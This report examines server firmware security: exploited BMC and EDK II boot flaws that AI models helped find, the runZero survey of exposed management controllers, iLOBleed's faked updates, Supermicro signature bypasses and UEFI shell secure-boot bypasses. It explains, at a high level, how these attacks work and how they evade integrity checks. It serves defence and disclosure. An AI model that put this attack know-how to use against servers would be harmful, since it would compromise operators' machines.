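On 25 June 2025 the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, where it was apparently the first BMC flaw. AMI's fix had by then been available to server makers for more than three months. NIST records a deadline of 16 July to apply the maker's fix or, if there was none, stop using the product.

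The catalogue entry means US officials had evidence of real attacks, but the official records don't identify the attackers or victims, or give the number of attacks. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* notes that security software on the operating system cannot detect an attack on the BMC, so victims may not have noticed. Operators therefore have good reason to install the fix but no basis for estimating how likely an attack was.

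### A memory error from 2008

The open-source project TianoCore maintains EDK II, and the firmware suppliers AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all use its code. AMI therefore supplies code for both the BMC and UEFI. ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026) reports that the faulty part is also in Project Mu, Microsoft's version of EDK II.

The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the code for network boot, which lets a machine load its operating system from another computer instead of its own drive. The code can copy an incoming network message into a space in memory that is too small for it. This at least crashes the machine and stops it from starting, and at worst lets an attacker without a password run code before the operating system loads.

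TianoCore published its advisory on 22 October 2026 and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) summarises the conditions for an attack:

- The machine must be in the middle of a network boot.
- The attacker must be able to send messages to its network address at that moment.
- To run code, and not merely crash the machine, the attacker must also know which build of the firmware it has.

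Press reports give the flaw's age as either 16 or 18 years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) dates the faulty length calculation to April 2008 and says developers carried it into new code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, in November 2010. The flaw affects both IPv4 and IPv6, so 18 years is the better figure.

*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in that time maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and automated testing projects had targeted it. In January 2024, researchers at Quarkslab disclosed nine other flaws, together known as PixieFail, in the same network package. Outside code review can evidently miss a serious error even in public code that people already distrust.

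Google's firmware security team discovered the flaw in May 2026 with a system based on Gemini models. Before an engineer looks at a possible flaw, the system cross-checks it and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September from the source code alone.

Google's engineers then used the flaw in a laboratory test to disable the firmware's signature checks and start an unsigned operating system while secure boot was still switched on.

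### Does it threaten "most servers"?

Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) took its headline from Ars Technica. Fadilpašić (2026) was slightly more cautious in *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*. The claim is plausible if it means that most servers contain the faulty code, since EDK II underlies most server firmware and Faisal reports that every release had the flaw until the fix. But nobody has counted the affected servers, as Claessens (2026) points out in *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*.

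A server can also contain the faulty code without being open to attack. If it starts from its own drive without trying the network first, it never reaches that code, so the headline is an exaggeration for an ordinary office server set up this way.

MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) notes that data centres routinely use network boot to install and recover servers, and that many servers try it first whenever they are switched on. Each boot gives an attacker only a short opportunity, but an AI data centre with a large fleet provides many.

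Suppose an operator has 2,500 servers, each of which restarts once every 30 days and spends two minutes in network boot. Each server is exposed about 0.005% of the time. But the fleet performs about 83 network boots a day, so an intruder who can reach the boot network would not have to wait long. The intruder also needs to know the firmware build, but this is less of an obstacle in a fleet where thousands of servers may run the same one.

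If a company that rents out whole servers reinstalls each one over the network between customers, the step that removes the last customer's files runs the faulty code. Whether another customer could exploit this depends on how well the operator has isolated the boot network.

The MegaRAC flaw still looks more dangerous than the EDK II flaw. A BMC accepts connections at any time, and attackers are known to have used the MegaRAC flaw. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) found no reported attacks using the EDK II flaw as of 2 December, and the US catalogue did not include it, though three public code repositories reportedly contained exploits for it.

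### Every integrity check passes

Firmware with either flaw can have a valid signature, match a hash in Eclypsium's known-good collection and match the server's baseline. The fixed firmware is more likely to raise an alert, because its hash differs from the baseline and Eclypsium may not have added that hash to its collection yet.

To find the flaw, a monitoring service has to compare an inventory of each server's components, firmware versions and settings with the makers' security notices. For an invented fleet of 2,500 servers, the result for the EDK II flaw might look like this:

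| Servers | Firmware | Fixed build available | Network boot | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Fixed | Yes | On | None |
| 900 | Flawed | Yes | On | Update these first |
| 400 | Flawed | Not yet | On | Turn network boot off or isolate the boot network |
| 200 | Flawed | Not yet | Off | Keep it off until the fix arrives |

All 2,500 servers would pass an integrity check, but the inventory shows that 1,300 of them have both the faulty code and network boot. The operator can fix 900 of those now.

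It is hard to identify which version of EDK II a server uses. An operator might see only "BIOS 2.4", a label chosen by the server maker that doesn't indicate the EDK II version. TianoCore's advisory doesn't match such labels to EDK II versions. According to EconoTimes, the advisory lists the affected version as the development code of 14 September 2026. A tool that checked only for that version would clear a server built from 2020 code, which has the same flaw.

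A tool that checks only the EDK II version can also report a flaw that has already been fixed, because a maker can add the fix to an old version without adopting a newer one. An SBOM helps an operator find servers that contain EDK II, but it must record such fixes to show which servers are vulnerable.

For UEFI, a monitoring service can usually also copy the firmware from the flash chip, unpack it and look for the faulty network-boot code itself. It has to recognise the faulty instructions rather than search for one hash, because each maker compiles the source code in its own way and gets a different file.

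This option often isn't available for MegaRAC, because many current BMCs don't let software copy their firmware. The service then has only the version the BMC reports, which is enough to find servers that need an update but not to find a BMC that an attacker already controls.

An inventory also can't identify affected servers until somebody publishes the flaw. Google knew about the EDK II error in May, but operators had no public notice to check their servers against until October. Even a perfect inventory would not have revealed the error during the 18 years before that.

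Finding an exposed server would not show whether someone had already attacked it. Google's test altered the firmware's signature checks while the machine was starting. If an attacker changed only the copy in memory, a later scan of the flash chip would find the manufacturer's own code, and the secure boot setting would still read "on".

The TPM might not expose the attack either, because it relies on the firmware to measure the operating system. An attacker who controlled that firmware could, in principle, make it record the hash of the genuine operating system and then start a different one.

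### One fix, from source code to a running server

The EDK II fix has to pass through several organisations before it protects an AI server. By early December 2026 it had got this far:

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| May | Google finds the flaw |
| Early September | Anthropic finds it independently |
| 15 October | TianoCore adds the fix to the source code |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
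| 11–13 November | Dates of HPE's fixed firmware builds |
| 2 December | Other fixed firmware still arriving, model by model |

TianoCore controls the source code. The fix came about five months after Google's discovery. Researchers usually keep a flaw private for a while so that makers can prepare, which may explain part of the delay. But the network package had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February TianoCore ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained package.

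Writing the fix seems to have been the easier part. Anthropic's model produced one, along with tests and versions for older releases, and the company's researchers checked the work before sending the fix to the maintainers. When TianoCore published its advisory, the corrected code was in the project's main source but not in any release. According to ThreatRoundup, the flaw leaked, so some makers may have had less time than they expected.

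**A firmware supplier** such as AMI, Insyde or Phoenix then adds the fix to its own version of the code. It may have to update several releases, because server makers don't all use the latest one. A server maker that works directly from EDK II can skip this step.

**The server maker** adds the corrected code to the firmware for each server model, then tests and signs that firmware. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) gives the dates of HPE's builds, the first of which came 27 days after the source fix. MadRobot names Supermicro among the makers working with Anthropic on the problem. Reyes (2026) reported on 2 December, in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot*, that makers' updates were still arriving.

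A different UEFI flaw from 2026 suggests how long this stage can take. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, notified the board maker GIGABYTE on 8 April. GIGABYTE's statement, which CERT/CC published, describes adding AMI's patch to its firmware, checking that it worked and planning a public release before 14 July, up to 97 days after the notification. If a maker took 97 days from the EDK II fix of 15 October, its customers would get the update around 20 January 2027. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) also warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

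Makers have reason to test fixes carefully. Ubuntu, which distributes EDK II as firmware for virtual machines, issued fixes for some of the PixieFail flaws in November 2025. The update caused problems with network boot, and Ubuntu withdrew two of the fixes (*edk2 regression*, 2025). For a data centre that installs its servers over the network, such an update could be worse than the flaw, at least for a few days.

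**The operator** makes the final decision on whether to install an update. The hosts of Eclypsium's podcast discussed why operators put off large firmware updates. Fixing a few flaws may require installing a whole package, which can change settings or cause compatibility problems. NVIDIA's August package for the DGX B300 came out about two months before the EDK II fix, so if the B300's firmware has the flaw, its owners presumably need a later package.

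Updating UEFI also requires restarting the server, which interrupts any work on its GPUs. If each of 2,500 eight-GPU servers were out of use for an hour, the operator would lose 20,000 GPU-hours. It could update 50 servers at a time and finish in 50 hours, but a training run that uses all of them at once would have to stop or continue without the servers being updated. An operator that has rented out whole servers may also need its customers to agree to a time.

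The monitoring firm still has to add the new build's hash to its known-good collection. The service can then confirm which servers received the fix, which is more reliable than a record that somebody scheduled the update.

The podcast's hosts also discussed whether AI would speed up finding flaws more than fixing them. The EDK II case only partly supports that idea, because AI also wrote a fix. Testing, signing and installing fixes still takes months. Researchers now use AI to search BMC firmware as well, so fixes will probably arrive faster than operators are used to installing them.

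An operator can reduce the risk while it waits. For the PixieFail flaws, CERT/CC recommended turning off network boot where it isn't used and isolating the network it runs on, and both measures make sense here. An operator that needs network boot could turn it on only while installing a server. A monitoring service can then check that it is off everywhere else, and check again after each firmware update in case the update turned it back on.

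## The runZero survey: management controllers seen from the network

runZero's network scanner can find BMCs that an operator has forgotten, even on servers without monitoring software. In August 2026 HD Moore, the company's chief executive, presented a large scan of this kind at two security conferences. His team had also used AI to search BMC firmware for new flaws, and the scan measured how many devices had them.

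### How the scan worked

The list of targets came from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Moore's *Lights Out* describes 79 searches, each for one class of management device. Most were for BMCs, the rest for related equipment such as remotely controlled power strips. The searches relied on distinctive text, such as the title of a login page, because port numbers (which identify the services on a device) were unreliable. A search for one port number returned 10,400 records, almost all irrelevant. Adding a product name cut this to 511, all from the right maker. The merged results contained 170,869 addresses.

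The team's scanner, OOBscan, tried 63 ports at each address and sent queries that a BMC answers before login. It then used 148 rules to identify the maker and product from the replies. The scan changed nothing on the devices, but it did log in to 697 of them, completing a session without a password.

Replies came from 126,151 addresses, of which 27,796 looked like honeypots, decoys set up to attract and study attackers. One sign was the number of open ports. Real devices had between one and 11, so the team classed anything with 12 or more as a decoy. The scanner recorded the decoys but ran no further tests on them.

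Moore ran the same tests on 130,448 devices inside company networks. This was an anonymised sample, presumably from runZero's customers.

### From 2% to 23%

Moore's counts vary a little between passes, so these all come from one comparison:

| | Public internet | Inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open without a credential, counting only flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
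| Open without a credential, counting the new findings too | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The second and third rows cover the same devices, which were already open to attack before Moore's team found ways to get into them.

These percentages date from August, before the makers had finished testing the findings, so they may be somewhat high. Slides from Moore's second talk give different figures, which include default and weak passwords: 8% rising to 21% on the internet, and 12% rising to 30% inside companies. Scanner errors can also change the numbers. When the team ran stored replies through a new version of OOBscan, a fault in that version cut the count for one kind of default login from 11,761 to 2,614.

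The last row concerns IPMI, an older standard than Redfish for controlling BMCs over a network. During an IPMI login, the BMC sends a value computed from the account's password before the other side proves that it knows the password. An attacker can test guesses against that value on their own computer without causing failed logins on the BMC. The security researcher Dan Farmer published this weakness in 2013. The standard requires this exchange, so makers can't fix the weakness without departing from the standard.

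### Why the rate is higher inside companies

Part of the gap is an artefact. Moore left the decoys in the internet total, although the scanner never tested them, and the company sample contained none. If the comparison included about as many decoys as the team counted in the 126,151 replies, taking them out changes the result a good deal:

| Open without a credential | Internet, with decoys | Internet, without decoys | Inside companies |
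|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws known before | 2.0% | about 2.5% | 8.3% |
| New findings included | 22.9% | about 29.5% | 29.2% |

The gap disappears when the new findings are included, but devices inside companies were still more than three times as likely to be vulnerable to flaws that were already known.

Moore attributes the lower internet rate to survivor bias. A BMC with a well-known flaw doesn't last long on the public internet, because its owner fixes or disconnects it after a break-in or a warning. Inside a company, the same BMC can go unnoticed for years. This explanation fits the corrected figures well, since nobody could have weeded out devices for flaws that were still unpublished. The two samples also contain different mixes of products, which could account for some of the difference.

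### Lava's count

In July 2026 the security firm Lava published a narrower survey. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava found 36,872 BMCs answering IPMI on the public internet, of which 24,650 gave out a password hash. Moore's scan found 40,634 devices answering IPMI, of which 24,129 gave out a hash.

The two hash counts differ by only about 2%, which is reassuring, although both teams started from Shodan and could have missed the same devices. Moore counted many more exposed BMCs in total, over 82,000, because he included those he found through Redfish and other interfaces. BTW Media stresses that Lava measured an old flaw and did not discover a new one.

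Lava also looked at how easily someone could recover the passwords. It judged that about a third of the hashes would yield to public word lists or to predictable factory formats. Most of the BMCs came from Supermicro, whose newer servers each have their own factory password of exactly ten capital letters. That allows

$$26^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{14}$$

possibilities, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. A single AI server has that many GPUs. Each extra letter multiplies the time by 26, so 12 letters would take about four weeks and 16 letters about 35,000 years. Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer passwords for future hardware, and it already advises customers to replace the factory password during setup.

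One of Lava's tests directly involved AI infrastructure, at a US company that rents out whole GPU servers and had a published policy allowing tests of its internet-facing systems. Lava tried two neighbouring addresses and recovered both BMC passwords, which matched the factory format. The researchers went no further and reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure. Either password would have given an outsider the BMC's control over the machine, but two servers at one company are very little evidence of how common the mistake is.

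### Finding flaws with AI, and checking them

To look for new flaws, Moore's team gathered 282 firmware versions from 40 makers. They unpacked the files with ordinary tools, used a decompiler to turn the machine code back into something resembling source code, and had several AI models search the result for mistakes. The team could not read the firmware of some older Huawei BMCs, because Huawei encrypts it with a key that stays in a chip on the board.

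Using several models helped because their findings differed. In one trial, eight models analysed the same piece of HPE's BMC firmware, and the team checked 12 entries against the code line by line. All eight models reported six of the entries, but two of the others each came from a single model. Keeping only the reports on which models agree would have discarded those two, although it is a good way to remove false alarms.

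The project used 38 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in about a month. Nearly all of these were text that the models read repeatedly, and they generated only 161 million tokens. Unpacking and analysing the firmware took 5% of the total, reproducing flaws took 14%, and measuring them across real devices took 50%.

The team counted 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity, and drafted 35 advisories. It also wrote up 396 failed experiments.

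Checking a flaw takes so much work because someone has to trigger it on a working BMC. Only six of the firmware images started up in the team's emulator, a program that imitates the BMC's hardware, and an emulator can leave out details that determine whether anyone could reach the faulty code on a real board. The team also had nine physical servers, of five models from two makers, but they were slow to restart.

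A failed test can also be hard to interpret. In one test on an HPE controller, nothing happened because the team had used the wrong memory address, and the controller logged nothing. The result would have been the same if the controller had not had the flaw.

Apparent successes can mislead too. AI-assisted tests on emulated Supermicro BMCs seemed to show several ways to run commands, but Supermicro could not reproduce them on matching equipment, and runZero now describes them as leads for other researchers. In September, runZero wrote that the project had produced about 40 issues it was confident were real, far fewer than 123. Counting may explain some of the difference, since one advisory can cover several findings, but a buyer should still ask what a firm means by "confirmed".

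Companies such as Binarly, NetRise and Finite State sell firmware analysis. Anyone with ordinary AI models can now produce a long list of possible flaws, so a list alone is worth less. Findings tested on the customer's model of server are more valuable, but the seller needs the hardware and staff to test them.

The older kind of analysis, which identifies the components in a firmware file and looks up their known flaws, still seems worth paying for. Moore's code reading found no known flaws in bundled components, but an outside set of tools produced nine candidate flaws, seven of which were known flaws in such components.

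### What runZero disclosed

runZero published the flaws in stages as the makers responded:

| Date in 2026 | Maker or project | New flaws | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | OpenBMC | 2 | An attacker can log in without the password |
| 13 October | HPE | 6 | The same consequence on three older generations of BMC |
| 13 October | Huawei | 3 | A built-in key keeps working after an administrator resets the password |
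| 13 October | H3C | 1 | A user who may update firmware can replace the key that verifies it |
| 26 October | Avocent | 1 | An attacker can take over a console server without logging in |
| 26 October | Dell | 12 | IPMI stays reachable over IPv6 after an administrator turns it off |
| 26 October | Supermicro | 8 | A user with few rights can become an administrator |

That makes 33 new flaws. runZero also published further details of a Lenovo flaw that Lenovo had already fixed.

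The evidence for them varies. Dell's 12 flaws, all of low or medium severity, were found through firmware analysis and on emulated devices. Dell has not disputed them, but nobody has independently confirmed them on a physical server. Nobody has confirmed the H3C and Avocent flaws on a live device either.

The OpenBMC flaws are the most relevant to AI servers. Many companies adapt this open-source firmware and sell it under their own names, and the BMC on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU contains the affected code. The second flaw lets a user with few rights become an administrator, so an attacker could combine the two to take over the BMC. This requires several conditions, including that IPMI is reachable and that the attacker knows or guesses the name of an active account.

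An operator may not know that it has OpenBMC. runZero points out that the name on the server often doesn't indicate this, so the operator would need a detailed SBOM to find out.

On 4 November Moore (2026) wrote that the final advisories were out but many of the issues in OpenBMC and products based on it still had no fix. HPE's iLO 4 and older controllers will never get one because HPE no longer supports them. Moore advises turning IPMI off and, where possible, giving each BMC its own isolated section of the network.

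### What a scan can tell an operator

A scan is very good at finding BMCs and showing who can reach them. Network diagrams are less reliable, partly because many BMCs can share the server's ordinary network connection instead of using their own. An operator might therefore believe that its BMCs are on a separate network when some are on the servers' network.

The Dell IPv6 flaw is another case where a scan does better than a check of the settings. The BMC's settings show IPMI as off, but IPMI still answers over IPv6, so only a scan that includes IPv6 would detect it.

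Identifying the firmware is harder. Before login, many BMCs send an identifier that contains a board model or serial number, and their web pages and certificates give more clues. A scanner can often work out the product from these, and sometimes the likely version. OOBscan can also test for some flaws directly, which is better evidence than a version number.

The scan does not show whether anyone has altered the firmware, because the scanner never reads the flash chip and altered firmware can send the same replies as the original. The iLOBleed implant, for instance, stayed in place while falsely reporting that the administrator's firmware upgrades had worked.

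A network scan also doesn't test the connection inside the server between the operating system and the BMC. On many machines, anyone with administrator rights on the server can use this connection to control the BMC without a BMC password. Companies that rent out whole servers have good reason to disable it, and Moore recommends doing so before he discusses passwords.

### Dragos buys a scanner and a firmware analyst

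runZero and NetRise now belong to the same company, Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial equipment. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would buy a majority of Dragos, and that runZero and NetRise would operate under it, in deals worth $4.1 billion in total. Dragos lists data centres among the sectors it serves.

runZero can find a BMC and estimate its firmware version, and NetRise can list the components in that version and their known flaws. Using both, an operator could learn that the BMC at a particular address probably contains a flawed OpenBMC component, without installing anything on the server.

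runZero measured the problem and also sells a way to find it, as Eclypsium does. Moore published the scanner's code along with his slides, so his findings are easier to check than most vendors'.

### How far the samples represent AI data centres

Neither sample provides much evidence about the largest AI data centres, because well-run operators keep their BMCs off the internet. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of its own data centres, says its management networks are reachable only from within each data centre. An internet scan would therefore miss fleets like Cloudflare's and mostly find the servers of less careful owners.

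The company sample avoids that problem but contains a lot of old equipment. The scans captured administrator password hashes from 14,579 HPE controllers, and more than half were iLO 4, the generation that HPE no longer fixes. A new cluster of GPU servers would have few iLO 4 controllers, if any, so the 29.2% does not imply that about 730 servers in a fleet of 2,500 AI servers are open.

The results apply better to products that are also used in AI infrastructure, such as Supermicro's BMCs and NVIDIA's BlueField-3. A flaw in their firmware is the same wherever the server is, but whether an attacker can reach it depends on the operator's network.

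OOBscan is free, so an operator can measure its own exposure. The operator should run the scan from the internet, from its office network and from one of its own rental servers. The scan from the rental server would show whether a customer could reach the BMCs of other customers' machines.

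## Firmware that passes its own checks: iLOBleed and Supermicro

The iLOBleed implant stayed hidden in real attacks by reporting a false firmware version. Researchers have since found that Supermicro's BMCs accepted altered firmware as genuine, and that a diagnostic tool built into some servers' firmware let attackers bypass secure boot. These failures happened in different places, so a check that detects one can miss another.

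### iLOBleed: updates that never happened

HPE calls its BMC Integrated Lights-Out, or iLO. On 28 December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security firm in Tehran, reported an implant in iLO firmware. According to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, Amnpardaz had first seen the implant in 2020, and only in Iran.

The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that Amnpardaz had been investigating several break-ins in which the attacker hid in iLO to survive operating system reinstalls. The attacker had disguised the implant as an iLO module. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the implant blocked the update, faked its progress and displayed the new version number.

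Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* includes pictures of an infected controller that reported version 2.55 but still showed the login page from version 2.30, which HPE had since redesigned. An administrator who knew both designs could easily have spotted the difference. Critical Insight warned that the attackers would probably copy the new page next, so this clue may not have worked for long.

The attackers had also set the implant to wipe the server's disks repeatedly, so the server would lose its data again after its owner rebuilt it. Amnpardaz called this "a blatant mistake" for such expensive malware, because destroying data makes discovery more likely. An implant that only copied data might have stayed hidden much longer.

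Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or established how they installed the implant. HPE (2022) stated that the underlying flaw affected only iLO 4 and that it had issued a fix in 2017. Eclypsium thought some iLO 5 controllers could also be at risk if an attacker could reinstall older firmware on them. The two statements are compatible if HPE was describing the implant Amnpardaz found and Eclypsium was describing possible future attacks.

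A version check would have misled owners by listing the infected controllers as updated. A hash of the firmware would have exposed the implant, and Amnpardaz published hashes of both the infected and the original code. But HPE did not let owners read the firmware, so the researchers had to exploit known flaws in older versions of iLO to copy it.

Amnpardaz turned this method into an open-source tool. *What is iLO?*, a page on Amnpardaz's Padvish product site, explains that the tool copies the firmware and checks it against a list of genuine versions. Critical Insight advised against running it because it exploits flaws in the owner's controller and might void the warranty, and suggested contacting HPE instead. The tool presumably also fails on a controller whose flaws HPE has fixed, so an owner who updated promptly could not use it.

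### Supermicro: a genuine signature on altered firmware

iLO 4 had no separate hardware root of trust to check its firmware. Supermicro's BMCs do check a signature before they install an update, and some also have a root-of-trust feature. Researchers still got altered firmware past three successive versions of the signature check.

A firmware file for one of these BMCs has several regions, including the bootloader and the kernel, and a table that lists them. The BMC used the table to decide which regions to hash, then compared the result with Supermicro's signature. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* that the BMC took the table from the same file it was checking, so anyone who altered the file could also influence what the check covered. The signature was genuine, but it did not cover all the code that the BMC then ran.

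NVIDIA's offensive security team found the original flaw, separately from its audit of AMI's firmware. Binarly, the firmware analysis company that employs Anton Ivanov, then tested the fixes.

| Flaws disclosed | Found by | How the fix held up |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | NVIDIA | Binarly got around it |
| September 2025 | Binarly | Binarly got around it again |
| January 2026 | Binarly | Binarly reviewed the new code and considers the problem fixed |

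The September disclosure also covered a similar error in other Supermicro products. In *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), Binarly says the whole repair took more than a year and three full rounds of updates.

Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that an attacker who installed altered firmware this way would control the BMC, even after it restarted, and could reach the server's operating system. The severity scores are lower than this level of access suggests, presumably because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or has to trick an administrator into installing the file. The Hacker News (2025) gives 6.6 and 6.4 for the September flaws, and Thomas-Krenn-Wiki's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* lists both January 2026 flaws at 7.2.

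That condition offers less protection to a company that rents out whole servers, because a customer may be able to control the BMC from inside the server. Ivanov tested two server motherboards and does not say which AI servers, if any, had the flaws.

One of those motherboards had Supermicro's root-of-trust feature, which should have caught altered code when the BMC started. But it checked only the bootloader, so an altered kernel ran even with the feature on. An operator who saw "root of trust" in the specification could easily have assumed it covered the rest of the firmware.

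Supermicro confirmed Binarly's findings and issued updates. Supermicro's entry in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026) classifies one of the last two flaws as improper verification of a cryptographic signature. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recorded no exploitation of that flaw in January 2026. Binarly sells a product that detects these flaws, but Supermicro's confirmation reduces the concern about bias.

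Supermicro also responded to an earlier finding that its root of trust accepted test keys on some firmware, saying that additional checks used production keys. Ivanov replied that the new flaws showed any one of these checks could fail, so all of them needed to be secure.

Ivanov has two reservations about the final fix. Supermicro still signs new firmware with the same key, so the flawed versions still have valid signatures, although other checks now block their installation. On one of the boards, the old checks ran in a protected area, but the new ones run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker with full control of that system might be able to bypass them.

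Moore lists several comparable mistakes by other makers without naming the companies. One maker's BMC calculates a checksum when an administrator restores saved settings, then ignores the result. A checksum would in any case catch only accidental damage, because anyone who changes the file can calculate a new one.

### UEFI shells: a genuine tool that defeats secure boot

The UEFI shell is a command-line program that technicians use to diagnose and update a machine before its operating system loads. Many versions can change the machine's memory directly, including the part that makes the firmware check signatures. Eclypsium's *BombShell* points out that someone who starts such a shell can run unapproved code while the machine still reports that secure boot is on. It also reports that sellers of video game cheats already charge up to €40 a month for tools that work at this level.

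Some of these shells are separate files that a computer maker has signed. CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists 12 signed programs, 11 of them shells, that Martin Smolar of the security company ESET found could be misused. Each program endangers only machines that trust its maker's certificate. The remedy is to add the program to a list of those the firmware must block despite their valid signatures.

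Finding every such program is a big job. In *Signed and Dangerous*, Pagani and Vasilenko (2025) estimate that a modern machine typically trusts about 1,500 signed modules. They found 30 shells that hundreds of different devices would accept.

In September 2026 the centre published a second notice, VU#718077, about shells that makers had built into the firmware on the motherboard's flash chip. CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026) explains that many makers hide the shell when secure boot is on. Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium found that an attacker who could change the machine's start-up options could still launch it. GIGABYTE traced the problem to a logic error in the AMI code that removes the shell from those options.

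A list of forbidden programs may not stop a shell built into the firmware. Insyde says in the notice that code in some areas of the firmware can run without a signature during secure boot. Operators therefore need new firmware. AMI's *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates the flaw 8.7 and names the fixed version of its UEFI product. Cisco has released updates for a variant of the flaw in its servers and says there is no workaround.

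The notice covers 22 companies. AMI, Cisco, GIGABYTE and Insyde were affected, though Insyde expected the flaw to affect only a minority of its customers. Intel and Phoenix were not affected. The other 16, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, were listed as "unknown" when the notice came out, so their absence from the affected list does not show that they were unaffected.

A monitoring service that hashed the firmware would find that it matched the maker's release, because that release includes the shell. A change in the start-up options is a better clue, and the notice advises companies to monitor those options. An attacker who wants to use the shell at every start probably has to leave a changed option in place. However, malicious code that loads before the operating system could hide the change from a scanner running on that system.

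### Four ways to read firmware, ranked by trust

The table starts with the method that requires the most trust in the device. The entry for the shell covers whether a reading would reveal an attack, since a version check can often find firmware that needs an update.

| Method | What the operator must trust | iLOBleed | Altered Supermicro firmware | Misused built-in UEFI shell | Practical on thousands of running servers? |
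|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the device for its version | The firmware being checked | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copy the code with software on the server | The operating system, the scanner and the route to the chip | Not normally, because HPE blocked copying | Only if the BMC allows copying | Possibly, from the start-up options | Yes |
| Get a signed measurement from a separate root of trust | The root of trust, its keys and its choice of what to measure | Yes in principle, but iLO 4 had no hardware root of trust | Only if it measures the altered region | Only if it covers the start-up options or records that the shell ran | Yes, if the hardware supports it |
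| Remove the chip and read it directly | The reading equipment, the technician and the reference values | Yes | Yes | Possibly, from the start-up options | No |

Copying the firmware and comparing the whole copy with a reference value is much better than asking for the version. Repeating the maker's signature check would not be enough, because the altered Supermicro firmware passed that check. The copy can also be false if an attacker controls the operating system or the route to the chip.

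On some servers the operator could get a second copy of the UEFI code through the BMC. NVIDIA's team found a BMC that could read the motherboard's flash chip directly. If the two copies differed, the operator would know that something was wrong, but not whether the BMC or the operating system was at fault. That BMC could also write to the chip, so this kind of access is also a risk.

A signed measurement, which NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, is the best method for routine use across a fleet, but it only detects changes to what it covers. On the Supermicro board with the altered kernel, a measurement of only the bootloader would have matched the expected value and had a valid signature. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of the regions and settings that the root of trust measures.

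Removing the chip to read it avoids the server's software entirely, but somebody has to shut the server down and take it apart. If each BMC chip took an hour, a fleet of 2,500 servers would take one technician more than a working year. The operator would then have to start again, because each reading shows only what was on the chip that day.

Reading a random sample is more realistic. Suppose somebody had altered 2% of the fleet, or 50 servers. The chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of 150 would be roughly

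$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{150} \approx 95\%$$

That is 150 hours of work, or about four weeks for one technician. Sampling suits an acceptance check on a large delivery, especially if somebody altered a whole batch, which comparing servers within the fleet could miss. A sample of 150 has only a 6% chance of including a single affected server, so it is a poor way to find one implant.

The technician also has to read the entire chip. Moore describes a flaw in one maker's BMCs that lets an attacker leave code among the saved settings. The code runs each time the BMC starts, and resetting the BMC does not remove it. The firmware does not change, so a hash of the firmware regions alone would still match its reference value. The settings legitimately differ between servers and have no universal reference value, so somebody would have to inspect them or compare them with that server's baseline.

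Even a complete copy of the right chip's contents can miss code that exists only in memory, because that code disappears when the technician cuts the power. The copy also would not reveal an extra chip elsewhere on the board, the kind of implant alleged in the Supermicro spy-chip story.

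## The Supermicro spy-chip allegation: what firmware checks cannot see

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server motherboards. Apple, Amazon, Supermicro and senior US officials denied the story, but Bloomberg never retracted it. About eight years later, nobody has publicly shown an altered board. Whether or not the story was true, firmware checks can miss an added chip because it can leave all of the stored firmware unchanged.

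### What Bloomberg alleged

*China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018) reports Bloomberg's allegation that the Chinese military got the chips onto the boards during manufacturing in China and disguised them as another type of component. EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018) adds that Amazon supposedly found the first chip in 2015, and that it was not much bigger than a grain of rice.

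The China Project's *Did China successfully hack hardware at the CIA, Apple, Amazon* reports that a start-up, Elemental Technologies, used the boards in products it sold to the CIA, Apple, Amazon and nearly 30 other American companies. It also reports that Apple found unexpected chips in 2015, and that US investigators believed the chips could give hidden access to any network that contained one of the machines.

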